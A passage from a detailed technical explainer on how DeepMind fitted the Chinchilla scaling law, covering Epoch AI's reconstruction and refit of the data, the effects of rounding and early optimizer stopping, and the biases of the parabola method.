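For a run with a loss of 2.5 nats, a δ of 0.001 corresponds to an error of 0.0025 nat, far less than the variation Kaplan and colleagues saw between runs that differed only in random seed. Nearly every run is therefore in the linear part of the function, where the penalty is almost exactly δ times the size of the error, so in practice the team was minimizing the sum of absolute errors. Beyond the threshold, a larger error doesn't give a run more influence on the fit.

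Hoffmann and colleagues chose δ by testing how well the fit predicted larger, held-out runs. With larger values of δ, the formula overfitted the runs with little compute and predicted the bigger ones poorly. Lowering δ below 0.001 did not change the predictions. This is expected because once almost all the residuals are in the linear part, a smaller δ only scales the objective down and leaves its minimum where it was. Testing on larger runs was sensible because the formula is meant for extrapolation, but the team published no error figures for this comparison.

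### Keeping E, A and B positive

A negative E, A or B would make no sense as a part of the loss, so the team searched over log E, log A and log B instead. The logarithms can take any value, and exponentiating them always gives positive constants, so the optimizer needs no explicit bounds. The team searched over α and β directly.

In these terms, each part of the formula becomes an exponential. A/N^α, for example, is the exponential of log A − α log N. The predicted log loss is then

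log L̂ = log( exp(log E) + exp(log A − α log N) + exp(log B − β log D) ).

Mathematicians call this function, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, log-sum-exp. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the published fit gives exponents of 0.527, −2.463 and −1.950. Their exponentials are the three terms calculated earlier, which add up to 1.92 nats, and the logarithm of that sum is 0.653.

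The log-sum-exp form is also more numerically stable. During the search, A can be tens of billions and N^α can range from 1 to more than 10^20, and computing with such numbers directly loses precision or overflows. Standard log-sum-exp routines avoid this by subtracting the largest exponent from all three and adding it back at the end.

### Searching for the best constants

The team minimized the objective with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that moves downhill from a starting point. At each step it uses the current slope and a short record of previous steps to estimate how the surface curves and how far to go. It stops when further steps improve the objective by less than a preset tolerance.

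Such an algorithm finds the bottom of whichever valley it starts in, and the objective can have several. So the team ran it from a grid of starting points and kept the best result:

| Quantity | Starting values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 5 |
| β | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 5 |
| log E | −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 5 |
| log A | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 6 |
| log B | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 6 |

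The grid gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 6 × 6 = 4,500 searches. In ordinary units, it covers E from 0.37 to 2.7 nats and A and B from 1 to 72 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the best starting point was not on the edge of the grid, which is some evidence that the ranges were wide enough. This isn't evidence that each search reached a minimum, and Epoch AI later established in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the optimizer had stopped too early.

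Mlodozeniec and Frei write that the procedure has since become the standard way to fit scaling laws, and they call the grid's ranges and spacing entirely heuristic. They also point out that comparing the 4,500 searches shows which result is best, but not how much better the best possible fit would be.

The 2022 paper describes its fitting process thoroughly by the standards of the field. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed papers on scaling laws and found that over half either say nothing about their fitting process or leave out crucial parts, often the optimizer or the loss function. Hoffmann and colleagues gave both, along with δ and the full starting grid. They did not give the optimizer's stopping tolerance, and they published the losses of the individual runs only as coloured points in a plot.

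### The published constants and intervals

The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues attached no uncertainty to any of the five. They gave intervals only for the allocation exponents, which they could compare across the three methods:

| | Envelope method | Parabola method | Parametric fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for model size, a | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
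| Interval for a | 0.488 to 0.502 | 0.462 to 0.534 | 0.454 to 0.455 |
| Exponent for tokens, b | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Interval for b | 0.501 to 0.512 | 0.483 to 0.529 | 0.542 to 0.543 |
| Best model for Gopher's compute | 67 billion | 63 billion | 40 billion |

The three results are closer to one another than to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had estimated for the model-size exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from all three that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion.

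The intervals come from a bootstrap, a way of estimating how much a result depends on the particular data used. The team repeated the analysis on 100 random samples, each containing 80% of the dataset. Each interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the results, so it should contain the middle 80.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" does not specify whether a run could appear more than once in a sample. If each run could appear only once, the samples overlap heavily, and for a well-behaved estimate the spread of the results is only about half the true uncertainty. Every interval in the table could therefore be too narrow by a factor of two.

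### Warning signs in the paper's own tables

The parametric fit's interval for a is only 0.001 wide, about 70 times narrower than the parabola method's, and even a factor of two would not account for that. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so all else being equal, an interval 70 times narrower requires about 5,000 times as many runs. The parametric fit uses the data more efficiently because it estimates five numbers from the pooled runs, but there were only a few hundred runs in total.

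The intervals are also inconsistent with the estimates. The unrounded α and β give a = 0.4565, which the team rounded to 0.46. The unrounded value is outside the interval of 0.454 to 0.455, even though refits on samples of the same data should scatter around the full fit. The intervals for a and b are also inconsistent with each other. In the parametric fit, a and b add up to 1 by construction, so an a between 0.454 and 0.455 requires a b between 0.545 and 0.546, but the table lists 0.542 to 0.543.

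The largest discrepancy is in the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues printed the envelope method's projections in the main text, with a note that the other two methods gave similar ones, and put those in an appendix. Side by side, the tokens that each method gives for a compute-optimal model are:

| Parameters | Envelope method | Parabola method | Parametric fit | Parametric fit relative to envelope |
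|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 7.7 billion | 9.2 billion | 1.2 times |
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 20.0 billion | 27.1 billion | 1.3 times |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion | 2.0 times |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 2.7 times |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 12.0 trillion | 3.2 times |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion | 4.4 times |
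| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 292 trillion | 1,426 trillion | 6.6 times |

The envelope and parabola methods stay within 35% of each other over the whole range. The parametric fit is fairly close to them for small models, the sizes the team had trained in large numbers, but diverges as models grow because of a modest difference in exponents. Along the compute-optimal path, tokens grow as N^(b/a). That power is 1.0 for the envelope method, so a tenfold increase in model size multiplies the tokens by 10. It is about 1.2 for the parametric fit, which multiplies them by about 15. Gopher's compute budget was already 190 times the largest in the parabola experiment, so this difference compounds over a wide range.

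The constants printed in the main text do not reproduce the table's last column. For a 67-billion-parameter model, the formula gives 7.3 trillion tokens with the printed constants and 4.4 trillion with the unrounded ones, which is close to the table's 4.1 trillion. Most of the difference between the two results comes from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The appendix also lists 1.26×10^24 FLOP for the 175-billion-parameter model, which must be a misprint because it is less than the figure for the 67-billion-parameter model, and 6ND gives 1.26×10^25.

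### The authors' explanation of the gap

Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that, at large budgets, the parametric fit favoured smaller models than their other two methods did. Runs with at most 10^21 FLOP had larger residuals than the bigger runs. The Huber loss limits the influence of poorly fitted points, so in their account it automatically treated the low-compute runs as outliers and gave more weight to the high-compute ones. They had also seen a slight curvature in the trend of best model size against compute, with the larger runs pointing towards smaller models than the small runs did. A fit that gives more weight to the larger runs would therefore recommend smaller models.

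The explanation is coherent, but it requires treating much of the data as outliers, because eight of the nine budgets in the parabola experiment are at or below 10^21 FLOP. The Huber loss also doesn't inherently favour large runs. Because δ is so small, almost every run has the same influence on the fit. Larger runs gain influence only relative to a squared-error fit, which the badly fitted small runs would have dominated.

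Epoch AI's refit is also evidence against this explanation, which implies that anyone who fits the same formula with the same objective will find the same gap. Epoch AI used losses reconstructed from the published plot and an optimizer that ran to convergence, and got an optimum of around 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the envelope and parabola methods.

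## Epoch AI's reconstruction of the data and its new constants

Hoffmann and colleagues published their fitting procedure but not the losses of the individual runs, so nobody outside DeepMind could repeat the fit directly. This mattered by 2024 because other researchers were using the constants, as were several of Epoch AI's own studies. *Chinchilla Scaling* lists studies that used them to weigh training costs against the cost of serving users, to estimate the carbon footprint of training, and to choose the size of TeenyTinyLlama, a small open model. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Josh You of Epoch AI therefore rebuilt the data from one of the 2022 paper's plots.

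### Reading the runs off a plot

The plot shows each run as a coloured dot. The dot's horizontal position gives the training compute, its vertical position gives the model size, and its colour gives the final loss. The paper's PDF stores the plot as a vector graphic, a list of drawing instructions that includes the coordinates and fill colour of every dot. The Epoch team wrote a program to collect these values.

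The team needed reference points to convert the plot's coordinates into FLOP and parameters. The model-size axis has no tick marks, so the team assumed that the middle of each text label lies level with its value. The plot doesn't show the number of tokens, so the team had to calculate it by dividing compute by 6N, where N is the number of parameters. If the extraction overstates a model's size by 5%, it therefore understates the model's tokens by about 5%.

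The loss was harder to recover. The colour bar runs from 2 to 5 nats on a logarithmic scale and has 256 colours, so each colour covers a band about 0.36% wide, or 0.009 nat for a run that ended at 2.5 nats. The team puts the precision of the recovered losses at about 0.01 nat.

The plot has 245 dots, although DeepMind trained more than 400 models. The reconstruction therefore covers about 60% of the runs at most.

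### Outside checks on the extraction

Within two weeks, the blog Shape of Code repeated the extraction directly from the original PDF, without Epoch's conversion to another file format, and published the result in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024). The compute values agreed with Epoch's to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10%. The blogger used the dashed line beside the plot's 40-billion label and the end of the plot at 100 billion as reference points. If the dashed line marks exactly 40 billion, Epoch's positions for the lower labels are out of proportion.

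The blogger corrected the positions and refitted the formula. A rose from 514.0 to 548.5, B fell from 2,115.2 to 2,113.2, and the other three constants stayed the same to two decimal places. The bootstrapped constants changed more, with A at 370 instead of 482, but each was still within about one standard error of Epoch's.

A few days after the blogger wrote to Besiroglu and Erdil, Besiroglu replied that the published figures for Gopher's budget put the dashed line at 39.5 or 39.6 billion parameters. The blogger then checked a neighbouring plot and found 39.554 billion. The blogger's original value was only slightly off, but the blogger had used the short gap between the two lines to set the scale of the whole axis, so the error grew to about 9% for models of 100 million parameters. Epoch's own label positions imply a line at 39.55 billion, so its model sizes were right. The "corrected" constants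 still in the blogger's post depend on the original value, which the blogger has since abandoned.

Even a real error of that size would have had little effect on the fit. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) reran Epoch's fitting code with three different sets of parameter counts for the DeepMind models. The counts differ by up to 15%, but the constants barely changed. They also showed that if every model size is wrong by the same factor, a change in the fitted value of A offsets nearly all of the error.

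The colour scale is a more serious limitation, which a later extraction avoided by using a different plot. In *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, Sun and Xiao (2026) decoded 115 runs from the 2022 paper's isoFLOP plot, where the height of each point gives its loss. Their refit put the allocation exponent a at about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide, compared with Epoch's 0.513 and an interval of almost the same width. This rules out imprecise reading of colours as the reason for Epoch's result on a. Sun and Xiao's headline comparison covers only that exponent, so it is weaker support for Epoch's values of E and β.

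Epoch raised a plotting mistake by DeepMind as a possible explanation. Epoch could not have detected such a mistake from either extraction, but it would have had to affect both plots.

### Five runs with very little text

In the reconstructed plot, some of the larger models trained with around 10^19 FLOP have losses up to 70% higher than others trained with similar compute. The five worst trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. With about 10^19 FLOP, this implies more than two billion parameters and less than a billion training tokens, while the 2022 paper gives a minimum of five billion tokens for its runs.

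Epoch could not explain the high losses and left the five runs out of its main fit, which uses the other 240. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), which reuses the data, attributes the outliers to poor optimization and drops the five runs with the highest loss. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits a related formula, in terms of network width and depth, to the same data. It drops the ten runs with the fewest tokens, arguing that runs this short have not yet settled into the power law. It drops ten because that number gave the smallest uncertainty, but choosing the cutoff this way tends to understate the uncertainty.

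### The refitted constants

Epoch minimized the same Huber objective as DeepMind, with the same threshold and grid of starting points. To estimate uncertainty, the team refitted the formula to 4,000 bootstrap samples, each containing 240 runs drawn at random with replacement. The standard error of a constant is the spread of its 4,000 values. The last column below shows the difference between DeepMind's and Epoch's estimates divided by the standard error.

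| Constant | 2022 fit, unrounded | Epoch AI's refit | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 | 4 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 | 0.6 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 | 1.3 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 | 4 |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.4565 | 0.513 | 0.018 | 3 |

The first version of *Chinchilla Scaling* gives two slightly different sets of constants. Its main equation has A = 514.0 and B = 2,115.2, from the full grid search, while its table has the values above, which became the standard ones. The differences are small compared with the standard errors. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* independently refitted the same data and got A = 477.82, B = 2,143.62, E = 1.8172, α = 0.3473 and β = 0.3672. Because both fits used the same 240 points, the refit checks Epoch's optimization but not its data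 extraction.

The standard error of *a* implies an 80% interval about 0.046 wide, compared with 0.001 in the 2022 paper. Narrowing the interval to 0.001 would take about half a million runs. Epoch's own rounded estimate is 600,000.

### Why E and β differ and the others do not

Epoch AI's refit barely changes the parameter term. For a model with one billion parameters, the term is 0.357 nat with Epoch's constants and 0.360 nat with DeepMind's. Consistent with this, neither α nor A differs significantly between the two fits. At 100 billion tokens, the refit moves about 0.1 nat from the data term to the floor, so more of the loss is irreducible. The rest of the data term shrinks faster as the training data grows.

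Epoch found no significant difference in B despite its fivefold rise, because B is an extrapolation to a single token and a small change in β changes it a lot. Raising β by 0.02, one standard error, requires raising B by nearly 60% to keep the same loss at ten billion tokens. The standard error of B is 62% of its value. The data determine β much better because it describes how steeply the loss falls across the runs themselves.

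The significance of the change in B also depends on the scale. The bootstrap values of B can't fall below zero but can go very high, so a logarithmic scale suits them better. On that scale, the gap between the original estimate of 411 and Epoch AI's 2,085 is roughly three standard errors, compared with 1.3 on a linear scale. The changes in B and β both reflect one change in the data term, B/D^β.

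### Testing all five constants together

Checking the constants one at a time ignores the links between them. Epoch therefore also ran a chi-squared test on all five. It starts from the hypothesis that DeepMind's constants were the best fit to its full dataset and that the reconstructed runs are a random subset of that dataset. Epoch's estimates should then scatter around DeepMind's, with the same pattern of spread and correlation as the bootstrap results. The test statistic is

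(μ − ν)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − ν),

where μ is the list of DeepMind's values (log A, log B, log E, α and β), ν is Epoch's list, and Σ is the covariance matrix from the 4,000 bootstrap fits. With only one constant, this would be the squared difference in standard errors. With five, it also accounts for which combinations of changes the data allow. If the hypothesis were true, the statistic would average 5.

The test of DeepMind's unrounded constants gives a p-value below 10^−48, which requires a test statistic of at least about 235. Squaring and adding the five differences in the table gives only about 35, so most of the evidence against DeepMind's constants comes from their combination. Several constants can change a lot together with little effect on the fit, but DeepMind's values are not one of the combinations that fit well.

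The exponent of −48 means little. The p-value depends on assuming that the normal distribution holds far beyond the range that 4,000 samples can test, and that the 245 plotted runs are a fair sample of the full set of more than 400. The first assumption affects the size of the p-value but hardly affects the conclusion. The second matters more, because a correct fit to the full data could fail this test if DeepMind plotted an unrepresentative subset.

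Epoch also compared how well the two sets of constants fit the reconstructed runs. In the first version of the paper, the refit had the smaller error on 90% of the runs. Epoch then treated the Huber objective as a probability distribution for the errors and compared how likely the data were under each set of constants. The log-likelihood was 880 for the refit and 635 for DeepMind's constants, which gives a p-value below 10^−100. DeepMind's formula overestimated the losses by 0.05 nat on average, of which the colour scale could account for at most 0.015.

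This evidence is weaker than it looks, because that version of the paper used the constants printed in the main text, which are rounded to two decimal places. For a model with one billion parameters trained on ten billion tokens, the printed constants give a predicted loss of 2.69 nats, while the unrounded constants and the refit both give 2.63. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 seems to explain most of the average overshoot. The formula with the printed constants does fit the runs badly, but DeepMind's actual fit was closer to the data than these comparisons suggest.

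Epoch adjusted DeepMind's E until the average error was zero, to remove any simple offset, but the remaining errors were still spread more widely than the refit's (p = 1.4 × 10^−10). The joint test against the unrounded constants, from the revised version of May 2024, is the better evidence that the two fits differ.

### The fit with the outliers kept

Excluding five runs could have produced this result, so Epoch repeated the analysis with all 245. The parameter term again changed little, with A at 463 and α at 0.35. E rose to 1.89 and β to 0.452, with a standard error of 0.05 for β. B rose to 12,530, with a standard error of about 61,600, roughly five times the estimate.

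Five runs out of 245 can do this even under a Huber loss because that loss limits the influence of runs with large errors, not of runs with unusual inputs. These five were trained on so little text that the data term makes up a large part of their loss, so even a limited influence on the fit steepens the curve. The two fits still nearly agree where most of the data are. At 100 billion tokens, E plus the data term is 2.02 nats with the outliers and 2.01 without them.

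DeepMind's 2022 constants fail the joint test in this version too, with a p-value of about 10^−35 or lower. E and β still differ significantly from DeepMind's values, though the evidence is weaker for β (p = 0.0017). The outliers therefore don't explain the disagreement with the 2022 fit, but they do change the estimate of β substantially.

Epoch lists the allocation exponent a as 0.512 with the outliers included, practically the same as without them. But the listed exponents, α = 0.35 and β = 0.452, give β/(α+β) = 0.56, which would mean that the best model size grows noticeably faster with compute than the best amount of text. Including the outliers also nearly doubles the standard error of a, from 0.018 to 0.032. It's safer to conclude that a is near one half with the outliers removed, and less certain with them included.

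Later researchers have mostly used versions of this dataset that omit the problem runs or cover only part of the plot. Mlodozeniec and Frei, for example, use 123 isoFLOP runs from Epoch's extraction as one of their four test cases and find that fits of nearly equal quality can extrapolate very differently.

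## Why the published constants were off, and what the error changes

DeepMind's constants differ from Epoch AI's because the 2022 paper printed β with too few digits and the optimizer used for the fit stopped before it reached the best values. The rounding affects only people who copy the constants from the main text, but the early stopping affects the unrounded constants too. Rounding worsened the formula's fit to the training runs more than early stopping did, while early stopping caused more of the error in the recommended model size.

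### One missing digit

The 2022 fit gave β = 0.2849, and the paper printed 0.28. The difference looks negligible, but β is an exponent on a very large number. D^β equals exp(β ln D), and ln D is 25.3 at 10^11 tokens, so lowering β by 0.0049 multiplies the data term by

exp(0.0049 × 25.3) ≈ 1.13.

Rounding β raises the data term by 13% at 10^11 training tokens, from 0.302 to 0.342 nat. The error grows with the number of tokens and reaches 16% at 10^13. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on 10^11 tokens, rounding α and E lowers the predicted loss enough to cancel about a quarter of the error, which leaves the prediction 0.03 nat too high.

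Rounding to two decimal places can shift an exponent by at most 0.005, and β shifted by nearly that much. Publishing β as 0.285 would have cut the error in the data term to about 0.3%. DeepMind could also have kept 0.28 and lowered B from 410.7 to 363, which would have made the data term right at 10^11 tokens and off by about 1% for every factor of ten away from there.

### How averaging stopped the optimizer

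The 2022 paper describes its objective as a sum of Huber losses over the training runs, but the code took their average. Dividing by the number of runs doesn't move the minimum, but it can change the result from an optimizer that stops when its progress falls below a fixed threshold.

The optimizer was L-BFGS-B, a variant of L-BFGS that can also handle bounds on the variables. In SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, this routine stops when either of two conditions holds. One concerns the improvement between successive values of the objective, f_k and f_(k+1):

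(f_k − f_(k+1)) / max(|f_k|, |f_(k+1)|, 1) ≤ ftol.

The other condition is that no component of the gradient is larger than a threshold called gtol. The defaults in SciPy's `minimize(method='L-BFGS-B')` are about 2.2 × 10^−9 for ftol and 10^−5 for gtol.

When the objective is below 1, the denominator in the first condition is exactly 1, so the routine compares the absolute improvement, not the relative one, with 2.2 × 10^−9. The slope test is always absolute. Averaging over 400 runs instead of summing them makes every improvement and every slope 400 times smaller, which has the same effect as loosening both thresholds 400-fold.

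The averaged objective is tiny. With δ = 0.001, a run whose loss the formula mispredicts by 1% has a Huber loss of about 10^−5. The log-likelihood discussed below implies an average of about 4 × 10^−6 for the best fit to Epoch AI's 240 reconstructed runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* reports 8 × 10^−6 for a Chinchilla fit to other runs.

On the 240 runs, DeepMind's unrounded constants give an average fitting loss of about 5 × 10^−6, so further searching could have lowered it by at most roughly 9 × 10^−7. That is about 400 times the stopping threshold, which means the search ends at any step that gains less than 1/400 of the remaining improvement. Had the code summed the losses instead of averaging them, the same improvement would have been nearly 100,000 times the threshold, and the search would have continued.

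The slope test has the same weakness. The Huber loss limits the slope with respect to each run's predicted log loss to δ, or 0.001. If the parameter term makes up 14% of a run's loss, that run contributes at most 0.00014 to the slope with respect to log A. Runs that the formula overestimates and runs that it underestimates contribute with opposite signs, so the average slope falls below 10^−5 when the two groups differ by less than about 7% of the total, for instance 128 runs against 112.

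### Why the search stalled where it did

Stopping the optimization early does harm because the five constants approach their best values at different rates. The rates differ because some combinations of changes barely affect the fit. Raising B, β and E together, for example, leaves the predicted loss almost unchanged over the range of the training runs. At ten billion tokens, E plus the data term is 2.275 nats with the unrounded constants and 2.276 with the refitted ones, although the refitted B is five times as large.

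Czech and colleagues fitted the constants by least squares to noise-free artificial data and found that the error rises about 3.5 × 10^11 times as sharply in the steepest direction as in the flattest. The steep directions were mostly changes in the exponents, and the flat ones were almost entirely changes in A and B. An optimizer can therefore meet its stopping rule by improving the exponents while A and B are still far from their best values. Searching over log A and log B, as DeepMind did, reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove the flat directions.

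The published values are consistent with this account. The search grid included starting points with log A and log B both equal to 5, and the fit ended with log A = 6.01 and log B = 6.02. Epoch AI's values are 6.18 and 7.64. If the best search began at one of those points, both logarithms moved by about 1 and then stopped, although log B was still far from Epoch AI's value. A and B may be nearly equal in the 2022 paper because they started from the same value.

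After Epoch AI published the first version of *Chinchilla Scaling*, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the 2022 paper, confirmed on Twitter that averaging the Huber losses had caused the early stop, as the revised version reports. A member of the replication team wrote on Hacker News that averaging the losses and keeping the default tolerances reproduces DeepMind's published law exactly. The match may not be exact, since Epoch had fewer runs than DeepMind and slightly imprecise losses. Still, reproducing the wrong result by repeating the mistake is much better evidence of the cause than a poor fit alone.

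The simplest fixes are to sum the losses, multiply the average by a large number, or tighten the tolerances. Czech and colleagues propose searching only over the exponents α and β. Once these are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds the best values of those three in one step. In their example, this reduces the ratio of steepest to flattest direction to about 11. The method relies on squared errors, so outliers need separate treatment, whereas the Huber loss handles them automatically.

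Researchers still use the faulty fitting procedure. Mlodozeniec and Frei followed what they describe as common practice, an averaged Huber loss with SciPy's default settings, on four collections of training runs. With a grid of starting points close to the 2022 one, their fits had objectives between 2% and 180% above the true minimum. By the estimates above, the objective for DeepMind's constants was about 20% above that of Epoch AI's fit on the reconstructed runs. Adding starting points helps only sometimes. On the runs for Meta's Llama 3, a grid of 32 gave a better fit than a grid of 3,125.

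### How much each fault hurt the fit

Epoch AI's log-likelihoods, which are higher for a better fit, separate the effects of the two faults. The revised paper gives a value for each of the three sets of constants. Its value for the rounded set is 562, which replaces the 635 in the first version. The last column below converts each value into a mean absolute error. This is possible because δ is so small that Epoch's error distribution is practically a Laplace distribution, whose log-likelihood depends only on the number of runs and the mean absolute error.

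| Constants | Log-likelihood, 240 runs | Log-likelihood, all 245 runs | Average error in the loss, 240 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, rounded | 562 | 532 | 1.8% |
| 2022, unrounded | 838 | 714 | 0.56% |
| Epoch AI's refit | 880 | 758 | 0.47% |

Restoring the missing digits raises the log-likelihood by 276, and running the optimizer to convergence raises it by another 42. Rounding therefore accounts for 87% of the log-likelihood gap between the printed constants and the refit. It also accounts for nearly all of the visible misfit, because the remaining difference in average error, 0.56% versus 0.47%, is hard to see on a graph.

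The smaller gap is still too large to be chance. Epoch's likelihood ratio test gives a p-value of about 10^−16 for it, but the test assumes that the errors of different runs are independent. That may not hold for runs read off the same colour scale, so the exact p-value deserves little weight. There are two better reasons to believe that the unrounded constants were not the best fit: the gap is almost the same, 43 units, when the five outliers are included, and Borgeaud's confirmation supports the finding.

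### Why the intervals were so narrow

The same fault made the confidence intervals in the 2022 paper implausibly narrow. A bootstrap measures uncertainty only if each refit reaches the best values for its own sample. DeepMind's refits also stopped early, so the constants stayed close to their starting values and came out nearly the same for every sample.

The narrow interval therefore reflected how consistently the optimizer stopped and gave almost no information about how well the data determined the exponents. Schaeffer (2023) remarked in his reading notes on the paper that the intervals were very narrow, more than a year before Epoch AI's analysis. Early stopping may also explain why the full fit's a lies outside its interval, since unfinished searches don't necessarily scatter around the full fit. It can't explain why the intervals for a and b don't add up to 1.

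DeepMind's interval for a was far too narrow for the number of runs behind it. Epoch estimates that an interval that narrow would need 600,000 runs. Epoch's 80% interval for a, based on 240 runs, is 2 × 1.28 × 0.018 ≈ 0.046 wide, which Epoch rounds to 0.05, or 50 times the width of DeepMind's. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, matching DeepMind's interval would take 50² = 2,500 times as many runs, and 240 × 2,500 = 600,000.

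*Chinchilla Scaling* gives the last product as 240 × 2,116, which is about 508,000. The factor 2,116 is 46², which comes from the unrounded width, so the paper mixes two versions of the same calculation.

The conclusion holds under more generous assumptions. The endpoints 0.454 and 0.455 are rounded, so the interval could be up to 0.002 wide. Overlapping bootstrap samples could understate the width by another factor of two, bringing it to 0.004. An interval that narrow would still require about 32,000 runs, and DeepMind had a little over 400. With 400 runs, Epoch's standard error implies an interval about 0.036 wide.

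### Three sets of constants at Gopher's budget

The faults also change the recommended model. The table gives the formula's best split of Gopher's 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP under each set of constants. The last two columns give the share of the budget that each choice would waste, first if Epoch AI's refit is right and then if the unrounded 2022 constants are right.

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Waste if the refit is right | Waste if the unrounded constants are right |
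|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, rounded | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 | 1.931 | 20% | 2% |
| 2022, unrounded | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 | 1.918 | 11% | 0% |
| Epoch AI's refit | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 1.974 | 0% | 10% |

Rounding the constants and stopping the optimization early both make the data term shrink too slowly as the amount of text grows, so both errors favor smaller models trained on more text. Correcting the rounding raises the best size from 32 to 40 billion parameters, and completing the optimization raises it from 40 to 72 billion. Early stopping therefore affected the choice of model size more, although it accounts for only 13% of the gap in log-likelihood. The unrounded and refitted constants predict nearly the same losses at the much smaller budgets of the training runs, but their predictions diverge when extrapolated to larger budgets.

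Model sizes can be compared only under one set of constants. The refitted formula predicts a slightly lower loss for the 72-billion-parameter model (1.974 nats) than for the 40-billion-parameter model (1.978 nats). The predicted loss in the last row is higher mainly because the refit has a higher floor, E, which doesn't depend on model size.

Chinchilla's size was close to optimal despite the error. The refit estimates that training with 70 billion parameters wasted less than 0.1% of the compute budget. Gopher still used its compute inefficiently, though the refit lowers its estimated waste from 66% to 47%.

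### Why the loss changes so little

Under the refit, shrinking the model from 72 to 40 billion parameters at a fixed compute budget raises the loss by only 0.0034 nat, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, as it is with the published constants. The parameter term rises by 0.0181 nat, from 0.0806 to 0.0987. The smaller model can train on 1.8 times as much text, which lowers the data term by 0.0147 nat, from 0.0766 to 0.0619, and offsets about four-fifths of that rise.

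The error is larger when measured in compute than in loss, because under the refit a tenfold increase in compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss. At Gopher's budget, using the unrounded constants to choose model size and training data would waste 11% of the compute. That is about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, more than twenty times the largest budget in DeepMind's isoFLOP experiments.

The error matters more to anyone using the formula to estimate how much extra training text would help. *Chinchilla Scaling* lists the blog post *chinchilla's wild implications* among the works that relied on the rounded constants published in 2022. The post used them to argue that developers might run out of training data. With the published constants, the data term makes up 66% of Chinchilla's reducible loss, and doubling its training text would lower the loss by 0.029 nat. With the refit, these figures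 are 48% and 0.017 nat. Doubling the number of parameters instead would lower the loss by 0.017 nat under either set of constants. At Chinchilla's scale, then, the refit predicts that doubling the text would lower the loss about as much as doubling the parameters, while the published constants predict that it would lower the loss much more.

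## Errors in the parabola method used as a check

With the optimizer run to convergence, the parametric fit gives 72 billion parameters as the best model size for Gopher's budget, compared with 67 billion from the envelope method and 63 billion from the parabola method. *Chinchilla Scaling* treats this agreement as further evidence for the new constants, which holds only if the older methods are reliable. In March 2026, Czech and colleagues showed that the parabola method also has errors. Those that follow from its mathematics are small at Chinchilla's scale, but those they measured on real training runs are as large as the gap that the refit closed.

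### Why the fitted minimum shifts

The parabola method reads the best model size off a parabola fitted to loss against the logarithm of model size at fixed compute. Under the Chinchilla formula, the isoFLOP curve is not a parabola. Let u be the natural logarithm of N/N_opt, and let R be the reducible loss at the optimum. The balance condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β then turns the formula into

L = E + R × [β·e^(−αu) + α·e^(βu)] / (α+β).

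Close to the optimum, this is approximately

L ≈ E + R × [1 + ½αβu² + ⅙αβ(β−α)u³].

The squared term alone would give a parabola with its minimum in the right place, but the cubic term makes the curve lopsided unless α and β are equal. With the published exponents, α is larger, so the loss rises faster below the optimal model size than above it. Because a parabola is symmetric, the best-fitting one has its minimum on the gentler side, at a model size that is slightly too large.

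The size of the shift follows from the least-squares equations. Suppose that an experiment trains 15 model sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from N_opt/k to k × N_opt (a ±k× grid). The logarithm of the fitted best size is then too high by about

(α − β)(ln k)² / 8.8.

With the published exponents and a ±16× grid, this expression equals 0.052, so the fitted minimum is a model 5.4% too large trained on 5.1% too few tokens. The expression does not depend on the compute budget or on E, A or B, so every fitted minimum is off by the same factor. A power law through the minima has the right exponent but the wrong intercept.

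Czech and colleagues demonstrated this on noise-free losses computed from the published formula, with every grid centred on the true optimum. The parabola method recovered the token exponent to six decimal places, but the base-10 logarithm of the intercept came out as −0.578 instead of −0.555, an error of 4.1%. In tokens, the shortfall is 5.1%, as the expression above predicts. The error vanished when both exponents were 0.31. With exponents of 0.465 and 0.155, an imbalance near the upper end of what published studies report, the shortfall reached 23%.

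### Grids in the wrong place

Nobody knows the best model size before running the experiment, so the grid of sizes tested is not centred on it. An isoFLOP curve bends less sharply at its minimum than away from it. A parabola fitted mostly to one side of the minimum therefore turns upwards too early, which puts its own minimum too close to the centre of the grid.

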